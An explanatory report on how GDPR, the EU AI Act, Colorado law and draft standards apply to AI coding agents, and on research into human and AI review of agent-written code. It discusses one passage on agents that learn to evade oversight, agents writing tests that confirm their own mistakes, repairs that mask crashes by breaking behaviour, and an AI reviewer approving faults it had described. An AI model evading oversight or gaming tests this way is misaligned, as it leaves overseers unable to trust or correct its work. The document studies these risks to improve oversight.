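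### How far upstream can a "decision" lie?

An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, divides Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions, the first of which is that there must be a decision about an individual. An automatic refusal by the scoring system meets all three, but a coding agent's change to a program fails the first because it isn't about any particular person.

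In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treated the credit agency's score, rather than the lender's refusal, as the decision. It relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The applicant had asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score, and SCHUFA had refused to reveal how it weighted the data. The CJEU reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score had been calculated.

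A second case settled what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, February 2025), the CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't follow it. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

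The words "actually applied" matter for software because a program may not match its design documents. The lender's documents may still describe a missing job history as "unknown", although the program has been entering a zero since the rewrite. An explanation copied from the documents would be wrong. An accurate one would tell the applicant that the system treated her as someone who had never had a job, and she would immediately recognize the mistake. The ruling could therefore give refused applicants the clue they lacked in the example, but only if Article 22 applies to the decision, they ask for an explanation, and the lender derives it from what the program did to their data.

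A court could arguably go one step further back and treat the change to the code as the decision. The court reads "decision" broadly and wants to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing a decision between several firms. In the example, the rewrite settled the outcome for 40 people a month, and the loan officer had no reason to treat any of them differently.

The arguments against treating the rewrite as a decision are stronger. SCHUFA calculated its score from one person's data and sent it to a bank that was deciding about that person. The coding agent can rewrite the program without any applicant's data, and nobody at the lender "draws strongly" on the rewrite when considering an application. The court also worried that applicants would have no source of information about their scores. Here, whoever produces the score must already explain it, including what the program did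 to the data, so applicants have that source even if the rewrite doesn't count as a decision.

A more promising argument would focus on running the program on one applicant's form, since that does process her personal data. But the zero changes the outcome for only 40 of the 400 applicants who lack a job history, or one in ten, whereas a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost every case.

Even if this argument succeeded, Article 22 would entitle each affected person to human intervention only after the event, and that person would first have to learn that the code had changed. It would still not require anyone to test the change.

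### Colorado's definitions

The Colorado General Assembly's definition of ADMT covers technology whose output is used in decisions about individuals. A lender's coding agent may read applicants' records while it tests a program, but its output is code. One could stretch the definition to cover the agent, since the lender uses that code to process applications. The act's duties would still not apply, because they cover only output that is a factor in the decision, and a loan officer doesn't weigh a program when considering a loan.

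The scoring system clearly qualifies. The program that feeds it is a harder case, because the act excludes narrow data-processing functions that neither make predictions about a consumer nor materially influence a decision. Copying answers from a form into a table looks like such a function. But the program's unnoticed flaw changes 40 outcomes a month, so whether the act excludes the program may depend on that flaw.

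"Developers" must document a system and give notice of updates. The term includes a company that makes a component for use in a covered system. A firm that sells form-reading software for credit scoring would therefore have these duties, unless somebody built its software into such a system without its actual knowledge. The maker of the coding agent supplied a tool rather than a component.

The definition of a developer excludes people who develop and use ADMT solely for research, provided they don't use it in a consequential decision as part of that research. It also excludes people who develop and use ADMT for internal purposes, provided they don't make it available to anyone else for use in a consequential decision. Another provision exempts drug and device makers' research that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees.

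A lender that builds its own scoring system falls into the second group. It is still a deployer, so it owes applicants notice and an opportunity for review, but it has none of a developer's duties. Under the act, a developer's records "include" version identifiers and changelogs, which list what changed in each version, while a deployer's records "may include" them. The lender could therefore argue that it need not keep a list of what its coding agent changed, as long as its other records show that it complied.

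For companies that count as developers, the rule on updates comes closest to dealing with AI-written code. A developer must tell deployers about any update, patch or new version that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance. It need not report routine maintenance or bug fixes that leave outputs and performance materially unchanged.

This distinction assumes that the developer knows what a fix does. Suppose a software company sells the form-reading program and has a coding agent rewrite it. The company wanted a tidier program that behaves as before, so it regards the rewrite as maintenance and tells nobody. If it had run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 applications, it would have found 400 rows that differed. The attorney general could rely on the phrase "reasonably should know," because a company that ships an agent's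 rewrite without such a comparison may well be expected to have known about the differences.

But the company could reply that only 40 outcomes changed, or 0.4% of all applications, and that this is not material. The act sets no threshold for materiality. If notice is due, the company must give it to the lender within a reasonable time. It may do so through public release notes if it alerts the lender to them directly. The rule doesn't require testing, but it encourages testing indirectly by making ignorance a poor excuse.

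The human reviewer of a refused application gets less help. The reviewer can't demand source code or model weights. The act does guarantee information about inputs and principal factors, but in the example this information could be accurate and still not reveal the fault, because employment history was a category of input both before and after the rewrite. In the EU, the authorities that supervise products on the market can obtain source code, as Nannini and colleagues note, but Article 14 does not extend this power to the deployer's overseers.

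Two smaller provisions may be more useful. A refused applicant can ask for the system's version number, where there is one, and the types and sources of data it used. If many complaints came from people refused by the same version, someone comparing them might suspect that version. Applicants can also ask how to correct factually wrong data. This right doesn't cover scores or predictions, but the zero is neither, so an applicant who discovered it could have it corrected in her own record, though not in anyone else's.

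| Law | What triggers the duty | Coding agent that rewrites the program | Lender's scoring system | Agent that runs experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in use | Not covered, unless its own purpose is high-risk | Covered | Not covered, unless its own purpose is high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects on a person | Not covered | Covered if the lender draws strongly on the score | Not covered, unless the experiment itself decides about people |
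| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output about a person that materially influences a consequential decision | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless its output influences such a decision |

### The strongest case for Article 14

A sympathetic court could read Article 14 broadly by relying on the parts that cover more than single outputs: monitoring for anomalies, built-in measures, the stop function and the link between oversight and the system's autonomy.

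On this reading, the company that sells the scoring system should foresee that faulty software will sometimes send the system bad data, and should build in an alert for sudden changes in its inputs. The lender's overseer would see the alert, stop the scoring and call an engineer. Stopping the system would protect everyone who would have applied before the repair. One can also argue that a provider whose coding agents rewrite its system every week creates more risk than one that updates its system yearly, and so owes stronger oversight measures under paragraph 3.

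How well this would work depends on which figures the overseer watches. Suppose 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants have truly never had a job. After the rewrite, the scoring system receives 500 zeros a month instead of 100. If that count normally varies only by chance, it typically swings by about √100, or 10, so a rise of 400 would stand out within days.

The number of refusals would give no such signal. If the lender normally refuses 30% of applicants, or 3,000 a month, chance alone typically moves the figure by about

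√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46.

The 40 wrongful refusals would disappear in that variation. Article 14 does not say which figures an overseer should be able to watch, so a provider could offer a chart of monthly refusals and plausibly claim to comply. If the hidden penalty for part-time workers in the earlier loan example had been there from the start, neither chart would reveal it, because nothing would change from month to month.

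Nannini and colleagues take the broad reading further for agents that are themselves high-risk. They argue that for actions that are hard to undo, such as deploying code to live systems, reviewing the action afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk to people would be unacceptable. The agent must ask a human for confirmation first. But this requirement applies only to agents with a high-risk purpose, such as managing critical infrastructure, and most coding agents have no such purpose.

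The text also limits how far a court could go. Article 14 covers a system in use and the people the deployer assigns to oversee it, who at the lender are probably loan officers. The lender would be wise to assign a data analyst as well, but the article doesn't require it. The "autonomy" in paragraph 3 means the high-risk system's autonomy, not that of the agent that maintains it. An alert can go off only after the faulty program has started to run. The broad reading therefore gives the lender a fair chance of noticing some flaws early, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the code before release, which is a matter for the Act's other articles.

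### The draft standard on human oversight

Harmonised standards will fill in much of the detail. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, say that the draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft was confidential, so they infer from Article 14 what any such standard would have to address. They say an agent might learn to evade oversight because its training data contains many examples of people or AI systems doing so, or because its later training rewarded evasion. Instructing the agent to behave may then fail, so they want providers to put limits outside the model and to document how autonomous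 a system is and whether it keeps learning after release.

That description of the standard is now out of date. The version of *AI trustworthiness framework* that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent out for public comment on 28 May 2026 is subtitled "Part 1: Logging" and covers only logging. Human oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body published that draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

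The new oversight draft partly supports the broad reading. Its table of contents, published by DIN, lists three kinds of measure: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously. Only the first resembles the loan officer's review of a file. Other headings cover overseers with too much to do, cases where a human can't technically intervene in time, and testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness of that bias mentioned in Article 14. No heading concerns how providers write or change a system's code.

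CEN's logging draft may matter more for flaws in code. Its examples of events include changes in data quality metrics, and a sudden rise in zeros would be one. It also has a section on events that may point to a substantial modification of the system. Where harm is irreversible, the draft requires providers to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. This process-level duty allows for harm that is discovered late.

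Nannini and colleagues say that ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight, assumes a system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. They think this assumption fails when several agents pass work to one another.

The European drafts could still change, though perhaps less than usual. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies in charge, decided that the most delayed standards may skip the final vote if the public comment stage goes well, and that any comments will be held over for the next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the secrecy of the drafting has also drawn official attention. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that in October 2026 the Official Journal cited its first standard under the AI Act, EN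 18286. The standard covers quality management by providers of high-risk systems, and the EU does not yet have an official standard for how people should oversee those systems.

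## What can a human reviewer of AI-written code see?

None of the three laws requires the lender to check what its coding agent writes. But programmers on a team commonly review one another's changes before the team uses them, and many teams also review an agent's changes. In some ways, code changes suit human review better than lending decisions do. The reviewer has one distinct change to judge, sees it before it affects any applicant, and can keep the old program running by rejecting it. But the reviewer may not be able to see the flaw.

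### From the task to the merge

At the lender, an engineer asks the agent to tidy up the program that reads application forms, without changing what the program does. The reviewer, usually a colleague, can read this instruction if the engineer copies it into the description of the change. But the instruction leaves out whatever the team takes for granted. If everyone knows that a blank job history means "unknown", probably nobody wrote it down.

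The agent then searches the code base, reads some of the files, tries edits, runs commands and perhaps abandons one approach for another. The log is long, and a reviewer normally starts from the finished code and the agent's summary. Suppose the agent considered keeping "unknown" but wrote a zero instead because the new table accepts only numbers. A reviewer who knew this would probably ask how the scoring system treats a zero, but in the finished code the zero looks like a harmless default.

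When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code base. The reviewer sees a "diff", which shows the lines the agent removed and added, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. The lender's diff might contain forty changed lines, one of which fills an empty field with a zero. The diff doesn't show the scoring system that will read the zero, because the agent didn't change it. The reviewer can open other files, but needs a reason to look there.

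Automated tests also run on the new code. Each test feeds the program an input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. The reviewer can read the tests and see which ones passed, but a pass means only that the result matched that expectation. If the agent wrote the tests too, they may contain the same mistake as the code. For example, a test that submits a form without a job history and expects a zero will pass, and the zero will look deliberate to the reviewer.

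The reviewer can now comment on particular lines or ask for changes, and the agent or the engineer revises the code. Sometimes the reviewer is another AI system. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 12,975 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, each with at least one recorded review. Agents alone had reviewed 7,625 of them, and humans alone had reviewed 1,316.

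Finally, somebody approves the change and merges it into the code base. The new program may not have processed any real applications yet, in which case nobody has seen how the zeros affect applicants' scores. A reviewer who knows the scoring system well could still catch the problem in a minute, but anyone else would have to guess that a line about empty fields can cause a loan to be refused.

### How developers oversee agents

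For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and most had seven or more years of programming experience.

The developers did much of their oversight before there was any code to review. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the code afterwards, and some were strict about it. One said they approved every line, and another said they sometimes checked an agent's code more stringently than a person's. With prototypes, they were happy to let the agent run more or less freely.

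The developers found reviewing hard because they hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out where to change a font size. Corrections added to the work because an agent that fixes one problem may also alter other parts of the code, and the developer then feels obliged to read everything again.

To cope, they took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and file lists for anything odd, and trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". A reviewer could do all of this and still miss the lender's zero. The plan might include the step "fill in missing values", the agent's tests would pass, the program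 would look tidy in a skim, and a reviewer who had never worked on credit scoring would have no reason to object.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their study can't show how many bugs the shortcuts let through, because it relies on developers' own accounts of their work, which leave out the bugs they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most delegated fairly small tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so there may be fewer mistakes to find, though developers may also have less reason to look for them.

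Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more pessimistically that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. Their argument builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when something goes wrong. With coding agents, a developer who approves one request after another stops reading them closely. A developer who no longer writes code gradually loses the skill needed to judge it, and people who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire that skill. If companies train new models on users' approvals, careless approvals could also teach the models to produce work that merely looks right.

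The mechanism is plausible, and automation bias is well documented in other fields. But this is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, several of which concern quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues' claims about experienced developers who oversee coding agents rely heavily on the same 17 interviews, which Passi helped to write up, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. A direct test would be to give the same developers code with planted bugs before and after a year of working with agents, and compare how many they find.

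### Looking for known bugs

Measuring a detection rate requires code with known bugs, people who review it, and a count of the bugs they find. Recent experiments usually lack one of these, so there is no reliable figure for the share of bugs a professional reviewer will notice in an agent's pull request.

The study closest to this question is discouraging but very small. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), participants worked with an AI coding assistant in 14 sessions, and only two (14%) caught security flaws that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit someone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were other security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had security flaws. The participants were building software, not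 reviewing a colleague's pull request, and the 14% is a share of participants, not of flaws.

Students did far better in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026). The researchers gave 917 students AI-written code that contained either the model's own mistakes or small bugs the researchers had inserted, and the students succeeded in 89.57% of the 2,636 sessions. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A programming exercise states what the program should do, so a student can run the code and see that the answer is wrong. Nobody had told the participants in the security sessions what a safe program would look like. The lender's reviewer is more like those participants, because the rule about blank job histories isn't written down anywhere.

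Reviewers also disagree with each other. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 bug fixes made by automatic repair tools, with five developers looking at each fix. All five agreed on 118, or 62.4%. For the other 71, a single reviewer's verdict would have depended partly on who the reviewer was.

Developers tend to say that they review code more carefully when they know an AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

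Reviewers' behaviour appears to change less. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files in which some passages were labelled as AI-written, though people had written all of the code. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex ones, but didn't scan them any more thoroughly. In a much larger experiment, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code lower when told its author was junior rather than senior.

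Both teams planted faults in the code, but neither reports how many the reviewers found. In the Microsoft experiment, though, comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one.

Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions to code. The label again made no clear difference, but developers accepted wrong revisions more often as the code became more complex. This matters for agents because their changes tend to be long.

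### Twice as many changes

Even a good reviewer needs time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

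The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that developers spend 10–15% of their time on code review, which is about five hours of a 40-hour week. Suppose a developer used to review ten changes in those five hours and now receives twenty. If total review time stays the same, the average time per change falls from 30 minutes to 15. Changes also grew at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the median pull request went from 35 changed lines to 61.

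| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to review per week | 10 | 20 |
| Lines per change | 35 | 61 |
| Minutes per change | 30 | 15 |
| Seconds per line | 51 | 15 |

To keep reading at the old pace, the reviewer would need

20 × 61 × 51 seconds ≈ 17 hours a week,

which is more than two full working days. With only five hours, the reviewer could read five or six of the twenty changes as carefully as before and would have to wave the rest through. Something like this seems to have happened at the company. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. A silent approval can of course follow a careful reading, and not every line deserves 51 seconds.

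Human review has kept pace better in the open-source repositories of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that a human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests there that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before coding agents arrived. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use.

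### Did review hold up?

Although review at the company was thinner, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

This can be read as good news, because if reviewers had started to let through many more serious bugs, some would have broken things quickly and forced the company to undo the changes. AI-written pull requests also attracted about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and were no less likely to get a human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code. But human review alone had clearly shrunk at the company, so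 if review held up there, it did so through a mixture of human and AI review.

The other reading is that reverts are a poor measure of what reviewers miss. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing it is better than repairing it. At the lender, it might take seven months for anyone to connect the wrongful refusals with the rewrite. By then, other changes would depend on the new program, so an engineer would correct the line with the zero instead of reverting the rewrite. Hundreds of people would have been wrongly refused loans because of a flaw that never appeared in the count of reverts. Rapid growth in the number of changes also makes the revert rate look too low, because each month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer.

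He and his colleagues also estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs that nobody had found time for, or with new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which without the company's records of reported problems.

It is also possible that human comments never prevented many reverts. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which most changes resulting from code review improved the code's structure or documentation rather than how the program worked. If so, a company could halve its share of commented reviews and see little difference in reverts, while its code slowly became harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say that their measures miss defects,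 incidents and maintainability. That limited conclusion seems right, because the flat revert rate is evidence against a large increase in obvious failures but provides very little evidence about flaws like the lender's.

### Showing changes better

One response is to make changes easier to understand. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that agents' solutions are consistently longer than the reference solutions on a standard benchmark of real software problems. They want tools to give reviewers visual previews and interactive summaries. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest adding the agent's intent and reasoning to the diff, and one of their interviewees already has the agent draw a diagram of how data flow through a large pull request. In the lender's case, a diagram running from the application form to the scoring system would show the reviewer where the zero ends up.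 But because the agent draws the diagram, it could leave out the same connection it overlooked in the code.

There is little evidence that better displays help reviewers. When Khojah and colleagues showed reviewers the instruction that had supposedly produced a piece of code, 14 of the 32 used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The researchers didn't measure whether this helped them find more bugs. In a laboratory study of 28 students, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, telling participants that an AI had written the code improved some aspects of how they checked and repaired it. The best argument for smaller and simpler changes is indirect, based on the finding that developers accept more wrong revisions when the code is complex.

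### AI reviewers

The evidence that AI can find bugs is much stronger. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They then had AI reviewers examine that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. On 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, the best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most serious findings 71.9% of the time. A model released about five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

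The bugs that people found only after the merge are the most interesting here, because the original review did not stop them. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of them. For a company whose reviewers have fifteen seconds per line, that is a large improvement over approving the code without comment.

The AI reviewers did worst where the lender most needs help. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs couldn't be recognised from the diff alone. They also had more trouble with large changes and with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code. Some relied on misleading descriptions or comments. The benchmark measures only how many known bugs the AI finds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a human would have to sort through.

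*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test on flaws even more like the lender's. The functions in it were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One insurance calculation, for example, divided by 365 days even in a leap year. AI reviewers found anywhere from none to all of these bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. An AI reviewer that has never learned what the lender means by a blank job history could miss the lender's flaw, just as a new employee could.

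Having a model review code it wrote itself can be useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had proved to be insecure and asked the model that had written each one to review it. The models recognised 70 of them as insecure.

An AI reviewer can find a bug and still approve the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku approved 28 faulty fixes, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the fault. It may have treated the behaviour in question as something the task didn't require. A person who read the comments could have stopped some of those changes, but a company that merges whatever the AI approves would have merged them all. This is a reason to use AI reviewers to assist people rather than replace them.

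Whether people make good use of such help is less certain. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of code with planted problems, some of them starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers who were given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the problems it had pointed out. They found more low-severity problems than developers who worked unaided, but not more high-severity ones. Yang and colleagues, discussing the same experiment, add that the AI's review redirected the developers' attention without saving them time. Today's AI reviewers are far better than the ChatGPT of 2024, so the result may well be out of date, but an AI's score on its own still isn't enough to predict how well a human and an AI will do together.

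### Tests that the agent did not write

Wang and colleagues argue that when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, so the reviewer has to check them too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, adds that AI-written tests that run and pass are still worse at catching faults than human-written ones.

*PatchBench* (2026) shows how much a narrow test can miss. Agents had to repair security holes in programs, and each program came with an input that made it crash. The three best general-purpose agents stopped more than 97% of the crashes, but they solved only 57–59% of the tasks when the researchers also checked whether the repaired programs still behaved as they should. Many repairs prevented the crash by changing what the program did, for example by making it print the wrong output. A reviewer who saw only that the crash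 was gone would have approved these repairs.

Software can also generate independent tests. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a system that generates its own tests for fixes proposed by coding agents. The system rejected 105 of 245 wrong fixes (43%), but also 19 of 151 correct ones (13%). It would spare a human reviewer from checking many of the wrong fixes, but a reviewer who relied on it alone would accept more than half of them and reject some correct ones.

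For a rewrite like the lender's, comparing the old and new programs' output is an even simpler independent test. The reviewer doesn't need to suspect a problem with blank job histories, because the 400 changed rows would be hard to overlook. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that similar comparisons exposed mistakes in several fixes that had earlier passed as correct.

This works well when the new program should behave exactly like the old one. If the lender asks for something new, such as a way to count income from several part-time jobs, the old program doesn't have the right answers, and somebody who understands lending has to decide them. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought that people could stop reading an agent's code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have to think of the blank job history while writing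 the tests, instead of noticing it in the diff.

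## When do flaws in AI-written code come to light?

Comparing the output of the lender's old and new programs exposes the false zeros only because blank job histories are fairly common. If one applicant in 10,000 left theirs blank, a comparison on 1,000 applications would miss the flaw about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). Nobody would then see it until a later applicant left the job history blank. A flaw that exists at review but becomes visible only later is called a latent flaw.

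### How a flaw gets past review

Some flaws show up only when the program receives a rare input or someone uses a rarely used feature. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, describe a case from Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. The coding agent Devin made a function use an undefined variable called "cache". The rest of the program ran normally, but that function would crash when called. The maintainer fixed the error 42 days later. In Intel's librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that didn't exist, and the fix came more than three weeks later.

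An automatic code checker can flag an undefined name in seconds, and Liu and colleagues used such checkers to find problems of this kind. A flaw may therefore go unnoticed for a long time because nobody ran a checker, not because it was hard to find.

Other flaws cause no trouble until something outside the code changes. In December 2024, Devin added a request to an outside web service without setting a time limit. The request works as long as the service answers, but if the service hangs, the program may wait forever. The line was still in the latest version that Liu and colleagues examined.

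Security holes can go unnoticed until an attacker exploits them. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, Copilot wrote a database query that inserted a table name from the user directly into the command. The query gives the right answer for an ordinary name, so an ordinary test passes. But someone who typed a command instead of a name could access data they had no right to see. The query stayed in the code for several weeks.

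Code can also make other failures harder to notice. The most common problem in Liu and colleagues' data, with 41,374 cases, is code that catches errors of almost any kind. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a routine that silently ignored every failure to load a file. An error that would get somebody's attention if it crashed the program may go unnoticed if the program carries on with a missing value, as the lender's does.

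Finally, two changes can each be sound and still clash. Suppose one agent fills blank job histories with a zero while the scoring system ignores zeros, and another agent later makes the scoring system deduct points for them. Neither change does any harm without the other. A hundred changes form

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

If one in 1,000 pairs of changes clashed, a team making 100 changes would expect about five clashes, even if every change was fine by itself. The true rate may be far lower, because most changes touch unrelated parts of a program. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes, so the 3.1-fold rise in pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied means about 9.6 times as many pairs.

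A reviewer can in principle catch a clash between a new change and an earlier one, because the earlier one is already in the code base. This is harder when two changes are under review at once, since each reviewer sees the code base without the other change. No reviewer can check for a clash with a change that nobody has written yet. In the Hysteria2 project, Copilot wrote a system command in a form that lets attackers add their own commands if outside input ever reaches it. The command contained only fixed text, so it wasn't necessarily exploitable at the time, but a later change could have made it so. A developer removed the risky form before that happened.

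### Studies that found more fixes

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line that an agent or a person added, they looked for the first later commit (a saved change to the code) that altered or deleted it. They sorted these commits by purpose, mostly using the commit messages, and compared AI-written with human-written lines in the same project.

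Their main measure is the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 1.5 means that, among lines nobody has changed yet, an AI-written line is about 50% more likely to change over the next day than a human-written one.

For changes of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the data don't show a difference. For corrective maintenance, which means fixing bugs or security holes or undoing earlier changes, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the AI-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones, a difference of 13 lines in 1,000.

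Xia and Miller also ran a scanner that flags insecure patterns. Agents' commits introduced high-severity findings at 1.51 times the human rate per line of source code, but for findings of all severities the ratio was 1.14. When the AI-written share of a project's code rose by ten percentage points, commits in the following month had about 8% higher odds of being fixes.

AI-written and human-written code both received fixes fastest in the first few weeks. The AI curve rose above the human curve early, then ran roughly parallel to it. If flaws in AI-written code took unusually long to surface, the gap should have kept widening. Xia and Miller's data therefore suggest that AI-written code has more flaws, but not that people take longer to find them.

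Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found something similar by counting pull requests instead of lines. They looked for pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one, and used a language model to judge each candidate after checking its judgments against people's. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 merged AI-written pull requests had a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written pull requests (1.10 to 2.39). In both groups, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

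A third comparison, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), covers even less time. The researchers sampled 1,560 commits from each of five agents and from people. After three days, one week and three weeks, human commits were more likely than any agent's to still have all their added lines. The differences were small, and the researchers didn't examine why the lines had changed.

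### Studies that found no such excess

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the idea that teams merge AI-written code quickly and soon have to replace it. They followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source repositories until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months. By then, 28.0% of the AI-written lines had changed, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones. AI-written code lasted longer when each pull request counted equally (hazard ratio 0.83, range 0.75 to 0.93), but there was no clear difference when each line counted equally.

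Code can last because it works, or because nobody has found its flaws yet. Rahman and colleagues reasoned that if late-surfacing flaws explained the result, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes that AI-written code eventually gets. The shares were close, at 35.6% for AI-written and 32.5% for human-written code. (The first version of the paper reported a larger difference.)

AI-written and human-written code changed at the same rate in the first two weeks, but after 90 days AI-written code changed at a lower rate (hazard ratio 0.65). If flaws in AI-written code tended to be discovered late, we would expect the opposite pattern. This test can't detect flaws that surfaced after 2025.

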